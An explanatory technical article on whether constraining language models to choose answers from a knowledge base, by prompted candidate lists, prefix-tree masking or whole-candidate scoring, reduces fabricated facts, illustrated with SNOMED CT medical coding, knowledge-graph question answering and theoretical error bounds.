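# Choosing answers from a knowledge base instead of generating them, and whether this reduces fabricated facts

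## Choosing from a store and writing freely: the basic terms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. The text reads well but sometimes contains a name, date, code or reference that does not exist. One proposed remedy is to make the model choose from a set of answers that software draws from a knowledge base, instead of writing its own. A knowledge base, or store, is a collection of entries, facts or passages that exists separately from the model, such as a list of medical codes, a database or a library of documents.

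A system that can only choose its answers from a store cannot return anything the store lacks. Whether this eliminates fabricated facts depends on what "fabricated" means, as an example from medical coding shows.

### One phrase, coded three ways

Hospitals attach standard codes to the findings in patients' records so that computers can search and compare them. SNOMED CT is one of the most widely adopted vocabularies for this. Over 80 countries use it, and its international edition held more than 378,000 concepts in December 2025, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026). Each concept has a number, a description and links to other concepts. For example, concept 409609008 is "Radiologic infiltrate of lung", an abnormal shadow on a chest image.

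*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) includes a line from a hospital discharge summary in which the phrase "parenchymal infiltrates" should carry that code. Parenchyma is the working tissue of an organ, here the lung. A language model can arrive at a code for the phrase in three ways.

The model can write the code from memory. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contains the summary, the phrase and a request for a code. The model must then rely on what training stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Reasoning is little help because, as SNOMED International's *SCTID representation* explains, the digits carry no information about what the concept means. The model may write 409609008, or it may write 409609003, which looks just as valid but doesn't correspond to any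 concept.

The model can also write the code after a search program finds text related to the phrase, perhaps a page of the vocabulary's documentation, and adds it to the prompt. If the right code is on that page, the model can copy it. But it still writes the digits itself, so it can write digits that aren't on the page.

Alternatively, the model can choose from a list. In Born and colleagues' version, the search program fetches five entries, each a code with its description, and the model has to pick the best match. For this phrase, the list might contain "Radiologic infiltrate of lung" and also 231287002, "Infiltration", which is a procedure that a clinician performs on a patient.

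Codes make a good test case because a computer can spot an invented one. The last digit of every SNOMED code is a check digit, computed by a formula from the digits before it. According to SNOMED International's *Check-digit*, its purpose is to catch typing and copying errors. Only one last digit is correct for any given set of preceding digits, so if 409609008 is valid, 409609003 must be malformed. An invented code with a random last digit still has a one in ten chance of passing, but a lookup in the published release shows whether the code exists. Neither step takes medical judgment. An invented detail in a biography is much harder to catch, because someone has to research it and decide whether it was a mistake or a fair inference.

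### Generation, retrieval and selection

Free generation is the ordinary way of running a language model. The model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, the software takes one, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. Gu, Deng and Su (2022), in *Don't Generate, Discriminate*, give the mathematics in one line. A model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which factors into a product of next-token probabilities:

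p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training fits this distribution to a very large body of text, often by having the model predict each word from the words before it. The model then generates text that resembles the training text. It looks nothing up as it generates, and it can give a fairly high probability to a nine-digit string that nobody has assigned to a concept.

Writing after reading goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a term from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their store was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of at most 100 words. A retriever, the component that searches the store, turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers match the question's best. The model then writes its answer with those passages in view. For a question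 x, an answer y and retrieved passages z, one of their two versions computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) ∏ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. The product is the one from free generation with a passage added to the condition. The passage shifts the probabilities, and it excludes nothing. Lewis and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage, since the model can give a correct answer that none of the retrieved passages contains, which a system that only copies out spans of text cannot do. The same freedom lets in answers that are in no passage because they are made up.

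In selection, by contrast, the retriever takes a set of candidates C(q) from the store K for question q, and the answer has to be one of them. Gu and colleagues point out that a language model can score candidates without modification, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives a probability for any finished string, including answers that another program has proposed. Selection returns the candidate c in C(q) with the highest score s(q, c). Because C(q) is a subset of K, the answer is in K however bad the model's scores are, but it may still be the wrong answer to the question.

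It also holds only if the system enforces the choice, whether by scoring the candidates as above, blocking every token that would lead off the list (constrained decoding), or checking the answer afterwards. If the prompt only asks the model to choose, the model still writes the digits itself. *BioELX* (2026), on linking medical terms to a knowledge base, similarly distinguishes models that have to produce a name or identifier, which can produce one outside the knowledge base, from models that only score pairs of query and candidate, which generate no names.

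Labels in the literature do not follow these distinctions. *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has RAG in its system's name, but its prompt instructs the model to pick from a list, and the paper contrasts this with "traditional RAG". Born and colleagues also classify their five-candidate method as RAG. A claim that RAG does or does not prevent fabrication therefore means little unless we know whether the model wrote the answer or chose it.

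Selection has a ceiling, and its name is candidate recall: the share of questions for which the candidate set contains a correct answer. *Improving Candidate Generation for Low-resource Cross-lingual Entity Linking* (2020) defines it for N phrases as

r = (1/N) Σ δ(êᵢ ∈ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the list of candidates for phrase i, êᵢ is the correct entry, and δ is 1 if the list contains that entry and 0 if it does not. With r at 0.8, even a flawless chooser gets at most 80 of 100 phrases right. The definition comes with a convention that flatters it, since the paper ignores phrases whose correct entry is missing from the knowledge base altogether. A hospital cannot ignore them.

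Designers must decide what happens when no candidate fits, and the two medical systems differ on this point. Born and colleagues let the model reject all five candidates by returning nine zeros, which is a form of abstention. Chen and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt to select an exact number of candidates and give it no way to decline, which results in a forced choice if the right entry is absent.

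### Four errors under one word

Researchers use "hallucination" for most of the errors that can occur here, but they disagree on what it means. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods and mentions a common competing definition, text that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several overlapping classifications and concludes that the field is still working out its categories. Comparing chosen answers with written ones requires separate names for four errors.

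An invented item is an output, such as the code 409609003, that names something absent from the store it should come from. "Absent" means absent from a particular version of a particular store. Countries and companies add their own extensions to SNOMED CT, so a code that Britain's National Health Service created can be real in Britain but missing from the US release.

A wrong pick is an entry that exists in the store but does not answer the question. One example is code 231287002 for "infiltrates", which appeared in the earlier, published annotations of the discharge summaries until Born and colleagues replaced it. They call such cases alignment errors and use "hallucination" only for codes that are malformed or do not exist. Other researchers would call both hallucinations.

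An unsupported statement goes beyond its source or contradicts it. For example, a system could assign the correct code to the phrase in the discharge summary that infiltrates "cannot be seen", then write that the patient has infiltrates in the lung. The code would be genuine, but the claim would contradict the record. Many authors call a contradiction of the source "intrinsic". The meaning of the matching term, "extrinsic", has shifted. Some use it for statements that the source can neither confirm nor refute, some of which are true, while Kalai and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or the outside world.

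The last error is an accurate report of a false entry. The September 2023 US edition of SNOMED CT listed "Closed injury of head" as a kind of "Closed wound of head", a link that a physician had already judged inaccurate. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that this was one of 48 such links still in the edition. A link like this, which joins two entities by a relation, is called a triple, and a store made of triples is called a knowledge graph. A system that answers from this graph will report that a closed head injury is a closed wound, without having invented or misread anything.

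Stores also fail by leaving facts out. The same edition did not file osteoarthritis of the knee under arthritis of the knee, so no retriever could have fetched that fact. Lee and colleagues call a missing detail an error of omission and a wrong one an error of commission. By December 2025, maintainers had withdrawn 9,041 concepts from the international edition as outdated and 32,800 as ambiguous, but a system with an old copy of the store still offers them as valid candidates.

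Of the four errors, enforced selection rules out the invented item by design. The model can still pick the wrong entry, and when the correct entry never reached the candidate set, selection can cause this error where a model writing freely might have answered correctly. Selection prevents unsupported statements only if the answer consists solely of the chosen entry; they become possible again once the model writes a sentence around it. Selection offers no protection against a false entry, and may even make matters worse, because a model confined to the store cannot give a correct answer it might have learned elsewhere.

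### Faithful to the store, or true

The four errors involve two standards, faithfulness and truth. An answer is faithful to the store if the store supports it, and true if the world is as the answer describes. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) built a test for faithfulness alone. The test is whether a reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where s is a statement and P is the part of the source that supposedly supports it. The source can be a text or a knowledge graph. "According to the September 2023 edition of SNOMED CT, a closed injury of the head is a closed wound of the head" passes whether or not the claim about head injuries is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether statements are true and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

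*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the standard used to judge it. In its example, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering may call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone who counts hallucinations has to declare what serves as the reference for truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false under those terms. The statement about head injuries is therefore acceptable if the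 reference is SNOMED CT, but a hallucination if the reference is medical knowledge.

Gu and colleagues call a database query "faithful" if the database can execute it, but such a query can still answer the wrong question.

A study therefore has to measure both standards to show whether selection works. If it counts only invented codes, a program that returns 231287002 for every phrase gets a perfect score, and so does one that always abstains. Counting only correct answers doesn't distinguish invented codes from real codes that do not fit. For example, two systems might each get 30 phrases in 100 wrong, one by inventing codes and the other by picking the wrong real ones. Their accuracy is the same, but a lookup would catch all of the first system's errors before they reached a patient's record and none of the second's. Selection could leave accuracy unchanged while replacing errors that a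 computer can detect with errors that only a clinician can detect.

In an experiment, "correct" means that an answer agrees with the answer key. Under the older annotations, a system would have lost the point for choosing "Radiologic infiltrate of lung" and won it for choosing the procedure. Born and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the newer key, because they work for a company that sells coding software and used that software to make the revisions.

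Does making a language model choose its answers from a knowledge base stop it from naming things that aren't in the knowledge base? Does it also make the answers right more often, including when the candidates omit the right answer or include a false one?

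## How a system is made to choose

Designers get a language model to choose in three main ways. They can list the candidates in the prompt and ask for one of them, which is the simplest method and the least strict. They can block every token that would lead away from a permitted answer as the model writes. Or they can have an ordinary program assemble the candidates and use the model only to score them.

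### Listing the candidates in the prompt

Born and colleagues built their SNOMED CT system this way, in three steps. The model first reads a discharge summary and copies out the phrases that need codes, without assigning any codes yet. It gives each phrase a number showing which occurrence it is, so ("hypertension", 3) means the third appearance of the word "hypertension". With this numbering, the model doesn't have to count characters, which language models do badly.

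A retriever then compares each phrase with the full names of the SNOMED CT concepts. It represents each text as a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and measures how well two embeddings u and v match by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction, so the texts are usually about similar things. The software keeps the five concepts with the highest values. Finally, the model picks one of them or rejects all five.

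A longer list would contain the right concept more often. Born and colleagues limited the list to five candidates because clinical notes are long and they wanted the model to focus on the most relevant ones. They did not try other lengths, since they were studying invented codes, not retrieval quality.

Retrieval depends heavily on the search phrase. A retriever given only "parenchymal infiltrates" has to find "Radiologic infiltrate of lung" without the word "lung" or the surrounding sentence to help. *KREL* (2026), a system that assigns the diagnosis codes American hospitals use, addresses this in its extraction prompt. The model must output search descriptions, not codes, and keep the site, side, severity, stage and cause that the doctor recorded. If the model drops "left" or "acute", the correct code may never reach the candidate set.

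*UMCR* (2026) replaces the fixed list with a set of tools. The model can search the vocabulary, read a concept's definition, and look at broader, narrower and neighboring concepts. It must then either commit to a concept or "unlink" the phrase and give a reason. If it hasn't decided after eight steps, the system unlinks the phrase instead of forcing a choice.

None of these prompts can guarantee a real code, because the model still writes the code itself. In Born and colleagues' experiment, the prompt supplied real codes and worked well, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each still returned one code that does not exist, a rate of about 0.003%.

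A designer can restrict the system to the candidate set with a few lines of ordinary software that reject any model output outside it. Checking only that the output exists in the knowledge base isn't enough, because a model can ignore the candidates and write a real SNOMED CT code from memory, which would pass that check. The designer must also decide what the software does after a rejection. It could ask the model again, take the retriever's top candidate or leave the phrase uncoded, and these options lead to quite different errors.

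### Blocking tokens with a prefix tree

Instead of checking a system's output afterwards, designers can make the system unable to write a bad one. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) did this for Wikipedia titles. Its system, GENRE, reads a text with a name marked in it and writes the title of the Wikipedia article about the person or thing named. For "Leonardo" in a sentence about the Mona Lisa, it should write "Leonardo da Vinci".

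GENRE scores a title by multiplying the next-token probabilities described in the previous section. The software could score every title and pick the highest, but Wikipedia had about six million titles, and De Cao and colleagues judged that this would take too much computation. Instead, they let the model write the title and limit which tokens it can use.

The software uses a prefix tree, or trie, to restrict the model to permitted titles. If those titles are "New Haven", "New York" and "Boston", and each word is one token, the root of the tree has two branches, "New" and "Boston", and the "New" branch splits into "Haven" and "York". Each route from the root to a tip spells one permitted title. As the model writes, the software tracks its position in the tree and blocks, or masks, every token that doesn't continue a route from there. After "New", the model can write only "Haven" or "York".

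The full tree for Wikipedia had about six million tips and took up some 600 megabytes. Its size hardly affects the speed, because a title has six tokens on average and the model needs about six steps to write one, however many titles the tree holds. Adding an entry to the store requires adding its name to the tree, but no new training. De Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended. GENRE linked 33 of the 50 mentions correctly, including all 19 that matched the title exactly.

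The mask also made GENRE more accurate. De Cao and colleagues tested it on six collections of texts using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are right with the share of the correct links it finds. Without the mask, GENRE averaged 79.6. It averaged 85.1 when the mask allowed any Wikipedia title, and 88.8 when the mask allowed only a short list of candidates for each mention. One likely reason is that when GENRE would otherwise invent a title, which is always wrong, the mask makes it choose a real one that is sometimes right.

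Masks work less well on codes than on names. When De Cao and colleagues trained GENRE to write identification numbers instead of titles, its accuracy on one test fell from 88.8 to 68.5. Unlike digits, meaningful names give the model something to reason with at every token. For a vocabulary like SNOMED CT, this suggests building the tree from the concepts' descriptions and having the software look up the code afterwards. A tree of nine-digit codes would prevent invented codes equally well, but the model would have to choose among them digit by digit.

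The designer also decides how much of the store goes into the tree. *NaviGATE* (Peng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) fills in missing facts in knowledge graphs. Its retriever puts 20 candidates in the prompt, but its tree contains the name of every entity in the graph, so the model can still name an entity that the retriever missed. Each name in the tree ends with a stop token, which lets the model finish a short name that is also the beginning of a longer one. A tree of the whole store raises candidate recall to 1 for any question whose answer is in the store. It also lets the model choose from thousands of wrong entries, whereas a tree of the 20 candidates would contain only 19 wrong entries if the answer were among them.

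### Putting facts in the tree

GENRE and NaviGATE both guarantee a real name. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a guarantee about facts, so in their method, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (GCR), they filled the tree with paths through a knowledge graph. A path is a chain of triples, each starting where the last one ended. One of their examples is the question "Where is jamarcus russell from?", about an American football player.

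The software first finds JaMarcus Russell in Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. It collects every path of one or two triples that starts from him, writes each path as a line of text, splits the lines into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree. Luo and colleagues measured about 0.28 seconds for all of this. A language model that they trained for the task then writes a path under the mask, followed by an answer. For a question q, a path w made of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, and an answer a, the probability is

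P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) ∏ P(wᵢ | q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) C(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The mask C equals 1 if the tokens up to and including wᵢ are the beginning of a path in the tree, and 0 otherwise. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the model cannot write a path that is missing from the tree.

Without the mask, the model wrote this path for Russell:

JaMarcus Russell → people.person.place_of_birth → Tampa

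The model then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct but contradicts its own path. With the mask on, the model again began with Russell and the place-of-birth relation. No path in the tree continued from there with "Tampa", so C was 0 for that token and 1 for "Mobile". The model wrote "Mobile" and gave it as the answer. The mask would have ruled out "Tampa" even if the model had assigned it a thousand times the probability.

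The mask did not, however, make the model choose the relation for place of birth. The tree holds every short path from Russell, including whatever Freebase records about his career, and the mask allows all of them. The model still has to choose a path relevant to the question, and it is wrong if it chooses a real path that answers a different one.

The first factor in the formula, P(a | q, w), does not include C because GCR lifts the mask once the path is complete, and the model writes its answer freely. The system does this for ten paths at once and passes all ten, with their answers, to a larger general model such as GPT-4o-mini, which writes the final answer, also without a mask. Luo and colleagues define their "zero hallucination" claim in terms of the path, whereas the user sees an answer produced by ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, with unusually reliable text in the prompt.

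True triples can support a false conclusion. Luo and colleagues illustrate a path with an example in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, so one could infer that Alice is Charlie's mother. But she could be his stepmother. Another of their examples asks who Niall Ferguson's wife is. GCR's path runs from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path shows that the two have a child together, not that they are married. A mask can ensure that every step is in the graph, but not that the steps justify the answer.

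GCR's candidate recall is also limited, because its tree holds only paths of up to two triples. If each entity has E links, there are roughly Eᴸ paths of length L, so 50 links per entity give 2,500 paths of two triples and more than six million of four. *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by building the tree one triple at a time. At first the tree holds only the triples that involve an entity from the question. In the paper's example, that entity is the film *Blue Hawaii*, and the model can follow a relation to either the film's actors or its locations. It picks the location, Hawaii. The software then adds all the triples that involve Hawaii, and the model can choose the next link from the larger tree.

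Li and colleagues lift the mask between triples so that the model can comment on what it has found, and they reapply it when the model writes a special token that marks the start of a triple. The final answer is also free text. Because one irrelevant triple can send the rest of the chain in the wrong direction, the system can follow several chains in parallel and keep those with the highest total scores.

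### Scoring whole candidates

In Pangu, a system by Gu and colleagues, the language model only scores candidate database queries, which they call plans. A conventional program, which they call the agent, builds the plans. It uses only relations and classes that it has found in the knowledge graph, so the database can run every plan it offers.

A graph like Freebase, with 45 million entities and three billion facts, allows far too many queries to list in advance. Pangu therefore grows them in a loop:

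1. Start with the entities that the question mentions.
2. The agent extends each current plan by one operation in every way the graph allows.
3. The model scores each extended plan against the question.
4. The K plans with the highest scores survive, and the rest are dropped.
5. If the best new plan scores lower than the best plan of the round before, stop and return the earlier one. Otherwise go back to step 2.

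One of the test questions was "which software falls into both continuous integration and build automation genres?" The starting entities are the two genres, which are kinds of programming tool. Under Gu and colleagues' rules, the loop can reach the right query in a few rounds. In the first round, the agent's plans include "everything whose genre is continuous integration" and "everything whose genre is build automation". Both score well and stay in the search. The agent runs them, finds that their results overlap, and in the next round offers a plan that takes only the items in both. It can then add the condition that the items are software. It also offers longer plans, such as one that counts the results, but these fit the question less well and score lower, so the search stops.

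The stopping rule works only if the model's scores follow a particular order. Let u be the question, Cₜ the set of plans that the agent offers in round t, Gₜ the correct partial plans of that round, and c′ the complete correct plan. The scores s should satisfy

s(u, c₁) > s(u, c₂) for every c₁ in Gₜ and c₂ in Gₜ₋₁

s(u, c₁) > s(u, c₂) for every c₁ in Gₜ and every c₂ in Cₜ that is not in Gₜ

s(u, c′) > s(u, c) for every other plan c

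A correct partial plan should rank above the shorter correct plan it grew from, because it is more complete, and above the incorrect plans of its own round. The finished plan should rank above every other plan, including any longer one that contains it. The search may stop too early and return a query with a condition missing if the first requirement fails, or continue past the right answer if the last one does. Gu and colleagues train the model on these comparisons, with one extra round at the end to teach it when to stop, but nothing enforces the order.

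Having the agent write the plans has two practical advantages. Pangu uses the language model only to score each pair of question and plan, so it can use BERT, an older kind of language model that reads text but isn't built to write it. Gu and colleagues also point out that designers can control what the agent offers. If a database must never delete records at a user's request, the agent can leave that operation out. This is hard to do when a model writes a query token by token, because the first few tokens often don't show what the query will do.

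The main drawback is speed. A model that writes a query runs once for each token. In Pangu, the number of runs grows with the number of candidates, which varies widely from question to question. Gu and colleagues compared Pangu with ArcaneQA, a system that writes queries under a mask, using the same language model in both. Pangu took about twice as long, in training and in use, and needed about twice as much memory.

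### Why masking and scoring can disagree

A mask and a scorer can return different answers even with the same model and the same permitted answers. Suppose the only permitted answers to a question are New Haven and Boston. For the first token, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Boston" 0.4. But most of the probability on "New" comes from New York, and after "New" the model gives "Haven" only 0.05.

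The simplest way to generate an answer under a mask is to take the most probable permitted token at each step, which programmers call greedy decoding. The mask allows both "New" and "Boston" because each begins a permitted answer, and the software takes "New", the more probable of the two. The only branch of the tree after "New" is "Haven", so the mask blocks "York" and the system answers "New Haven", even though "Haven" had a low probability.

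A system that scores whole candidates multiplies each candidate's probabilities before choosing. New Haven gets 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and Boston gets 0.40, so the system answers Boston, which is about 13 times as likely under the model.

The mask made its mistake at the first token, where it counted the probability of New York toward New Haven. Gu and colleagues make the same criticism of masked writing in general, which they say "lacks a global view". On the question about the two software genres, ArcaneQA wrote the condition for continuous integration but ended the query without the one for build automation. The query was valid, but it would return tools that do not belong to the build automation genre.

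Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several unfinished answers at each step instead of one. De Cao and colleagues suggest keeping about ten. If the software keeps two, "New" and "Boston" both remain after the first step, and it can compare the answers once they are complete. The result then depends on whether the software, after the mask blocks some tokens, leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged or rescales them to add up to 1. "Haven" is the only token allowed after "New", so rescaling raises its probability from 0.05 to 1.

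| Permitted answer | First token | Second token | Product, not rescaled | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Boston | 0.4 | none | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Beam search returns Boston if the probabilities aren't rescaled. Rescaling removes the evidence against New Haven from the calculation, so beam search then returns New Haven, however wide the beam. With a rescaled mask, software that draws answers at random also favors New Haven, choosing it 60% of the time. The model's own probabilities for the two permitted answers would give New Haven 0.03 / 0.43, or about 7%.

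De Cao and colleagues tried GENRE with and without rescaling and found that it worked better without. The GCR formula does not rescale either, since it only multiplies by 1 or 0. Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues apply the mask before converting the model's raw scores into probabilities, and this conversion rescales them automatically. Two systems that both report "constrained decoding" can therefore pick different answers from the same list. Neither version returns invented items, so counting them would not reveal the difference.

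Scoring whole candidates also has weaknesses. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. When Gu and colleagues used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, as the scorer, it tended to favor short queries and queries that repeated the same relation. To counter the repetition, they multiplied each score by 0.7ⁿ, where n is the largest number of times any relation appears in the query. Pangu also only partly avoids the New Haven error. It compares complete plans within a round but keeps only the best K, so it permanently loses a correct query if one of the query's early stages scores too low.

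### Words, names or facts

A guarantee also depends on what the software treats as a single permitted item. *STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) treats each word as a permitted item. The system answers questions that require several passages of text. It collects the words of the question and the passages, removes common words such as "the", and lets the model build its answer from the rest.

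A model limited to words from the record can still produce a false statement. If the record reads "The right lung shows an infiltrate. The left lung is clear," the model can arrange the permitted words into "left lung shows infiltrate". Removing common words can make this worse, because many standard lists of such words include "no" and "not". A record that reads "no infiltrate" would then contribute only "infiltrate".

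Bi and colleagues also enforce the restriction on only some of the models they use. In Meta's open Llama models, they set the score of every forbidden word to negative infinity, which is a true mask. OpenAI did not give them access to that step in its GPT models, so for those they list the permitted words in the prompt and ask the model to keep to them. When asked what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was designed for, GPT-4 answered "siri remote and devices with netsupport manager software", but the correct answer was the function keys on a keyboard.

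Restricting the words brought modest gains. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a standard test of this kind, it raised GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers from 59.5% to 62%, a gain of five questions. The smaller of the two Llama 2 models, which used a real mask, answered 31% exactly correctly with and without it.

A mask can limit the model to whole entity names from a graph, rather than individual words. The model then can't invent a city, but it can still choose the wrong one. For example, it could answer Tampa when asked for JaMarcus Russell's birthplace, if Tampa is anywhere in the graph.

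When the unit is a triple, that answer is impossible. The model cannot join the beginning of one triple to the end of another, because the prefix tree restricts each token according to everything written since the triple began. After Russell and the relation for place of birth, the model can write only the birthplace that the graph records for him. STOC-TOT also works one token at a time, but it permits the same words at every point in the answer. A list of whole entries prevents such mixing too, as long as the software enforces the list. The model can return "Radiologic infiltrate of lung" or "Infiltration", but it cannot combine them into a third concept.

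Larger units also limit what a system can express. A model that may return only single triples cannot answer a question that requires two, such as who Thomas Ferguson's grandparents are, unless the graph already stores the answer as a triple. GCR and *Decoding on Graphs* therefore allow chains of triples, but both then let the model state its conclusion in free text, where it can again make claims that the graph does not contain.

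## What theory predicts, and whether choosing is easier than writing

A hard constraint, whether a mask, a scorer or a check on the output, prevents the model from inventing items, but the model can still give wrong answers. How often it does so depends on how often the retriever finds a correct entry, how often the model then picks it, and what the model does when the list contains no correct entry.

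### Counting the wrong answers

Let r be the candidate recall, p the share of picks that are right when a correct candidate is on the list, and a the abstention rate when there is none. For N questions, a system that never abstains while a correct candidate is available produces

right answers = N · r · p

wrong answers = N · [r(1 − p) + (1 − r)(1 − a)]

The first term in the square brackets covers questions where the right entry was among the options but the model chose another, and the second covers forced choices.

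If a retriever has a candidate recall of 84%, it finds a correct entry for 840 of 1,000 questions. If the model then picks the correct entry 90% of the time, it gets 756 of those questions right and 84 wrong. If it abstains on 48 (30%) of the other 160 questions, it picks a wrong entry for the remaining 112. That makes 196 wrong answers, none of them invented, and more than half come from questions with no correct candidate.

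If the model abstained on 90% of those questions instead of 30%, it would answer only 16 of them, and total wrong answers would fall to 100 with the same retriever and the same picks. But a prompt or threshold that makes a model reject more bad candidates usually makes it reject some good ones too. If the model also abstained on 10% of the questions that do have a correct candidate, dropping right and wrong picks at the same rate, it would lose 76 right answers and avoid only 8 more wrong ones.

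| Abstention | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% when no candidate is correct | 756 | 48 | 196 | 0 |
| 90% when no candidate is correct | 756 | 144 | 100 | 0 |
| 90% when none is correct, 10% when one is | 680 | 228 | 92 | 0 |

The system in the last row gives 76 fewer right answers than the one in the first row, and 104 fewer wrong ones. It is the better system if a wrong answer does at least three quarters as much harm as a right answer does good, as it surely does in a patient's record. Yet it would rank last on a benchmark that counts only right answers. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response on a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". They point out that this also applies to models with retrieval, which score best by guessing whenever the search finds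 nothing useful.

Their remedy is to state a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Random rejections would then make no difference to the score in the example, because the picks are right exactly 90% of the time.

Abstention works better when the rejected picks would have been wrong. If that were true of half of the 84 rejected questions, the system would end up with 714 right answers and 58 wrong ones. This requires probabilities that track correctness. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that models of up to 52 billion parameters were calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt showed lettered options and the model answered with a letter. Options given a probability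 of 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. Further training on human feedback appeared to upset the calibration, but a single adjustment to the probabilities restored most of it.

The same arithmetic shows when choosing gives more right answers than writing. If the model gets a share g of the questions right when it writes freely, selection beats it only if r · p is greater than g, or

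p > g / r

If the retriever finds the correct answer for 84% of questions and the model writes 70% of answers correctly, selection improves accuracy only if the model picks correctly more than 83% of the time when the correct answer has been retrieved. The model must therefore be noticeably better at picking answers than at writing them. A model that already writes 84% of answers correctly cannot gain accuracy from this retriever, however well it picks.

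### A lower bound on writing errors

Kalai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that writing is the harder task. Their theorem relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging whether a given response is valid. For each prompt c, they divide the plausible responses into a valid set V_c and an error set E_c, and they assume that the training text contains no errors. The writing error, err, is the probability that the model's output is an error.

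Half of the judging test consists of valid responses, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text. The other half consists of errors chosen uniformly at random. The model doubles as the judge. It counts as accepting a response if it would write that response with a probability above 1/min|E_c|, and as rejecting it otherwise. The judging error, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"), is the share of the test that it gets wrong. The theorem covers any base model, which is a model that has completed only the first stage of training, on a large body of text:

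err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The maximum and minimum are taken over all prompts. The first correction is small when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration at the judge's threshold, which is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training makes δ small. If δ were large, just rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the loss that training minimizes, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

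The proof compares the two kinds of error on each side of the threshold. Let K be the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and k the largest number of valid responses.

1. Above the threshold, the judge's mistakes are errors that it accepts. The model writes each of these with a probability above 1/K. In the judging test, the same error turns up with a probability of at most 1/(2K), because errors make up half of the test and there are at least K of them. Each one therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error.
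2. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. If these make up a share s of the training text, they add s/2 to the judging error. The model's own output also falls below the threshold with a probability of about s, give or take δ. Valid responses can account for at most k/K of that, since there are at most k per prompt and the model writes each with a probability of at most 1/K. The rest, at least s − k/K − δ, must be errors.
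3. Adding the two sides gives the theorem.

The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if it never saw the date, it can judge a proposed one no better than chance. Kalai and colleagues derive from this that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

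The theorem implies that writing errors are at least about twice as frequent as judging errors. It puts no upper limit on errors in choosing, so it does not prove that selection works.

The theorem also allows systems that never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a question-answer database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality still holds for this program because δ is large. The program is a selection system with perfect abstention, so the bound is not an argument against selection either.

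For multiple choice, they prove a separate result. If each question has exactly one correct response and at least C choices, then

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt

where opt is the lowest judging error that any model of the same family could achieve with any threshold. Suppose judging is no better than a coin flip, so that opt is 1/2. With five choices, the bound is 80%, exactly the error rate of random guessing. With opt at 10%, at least 16% of the picks are still wrong. A short list makes guessing more successful, but the model still has to tell right from wrong.

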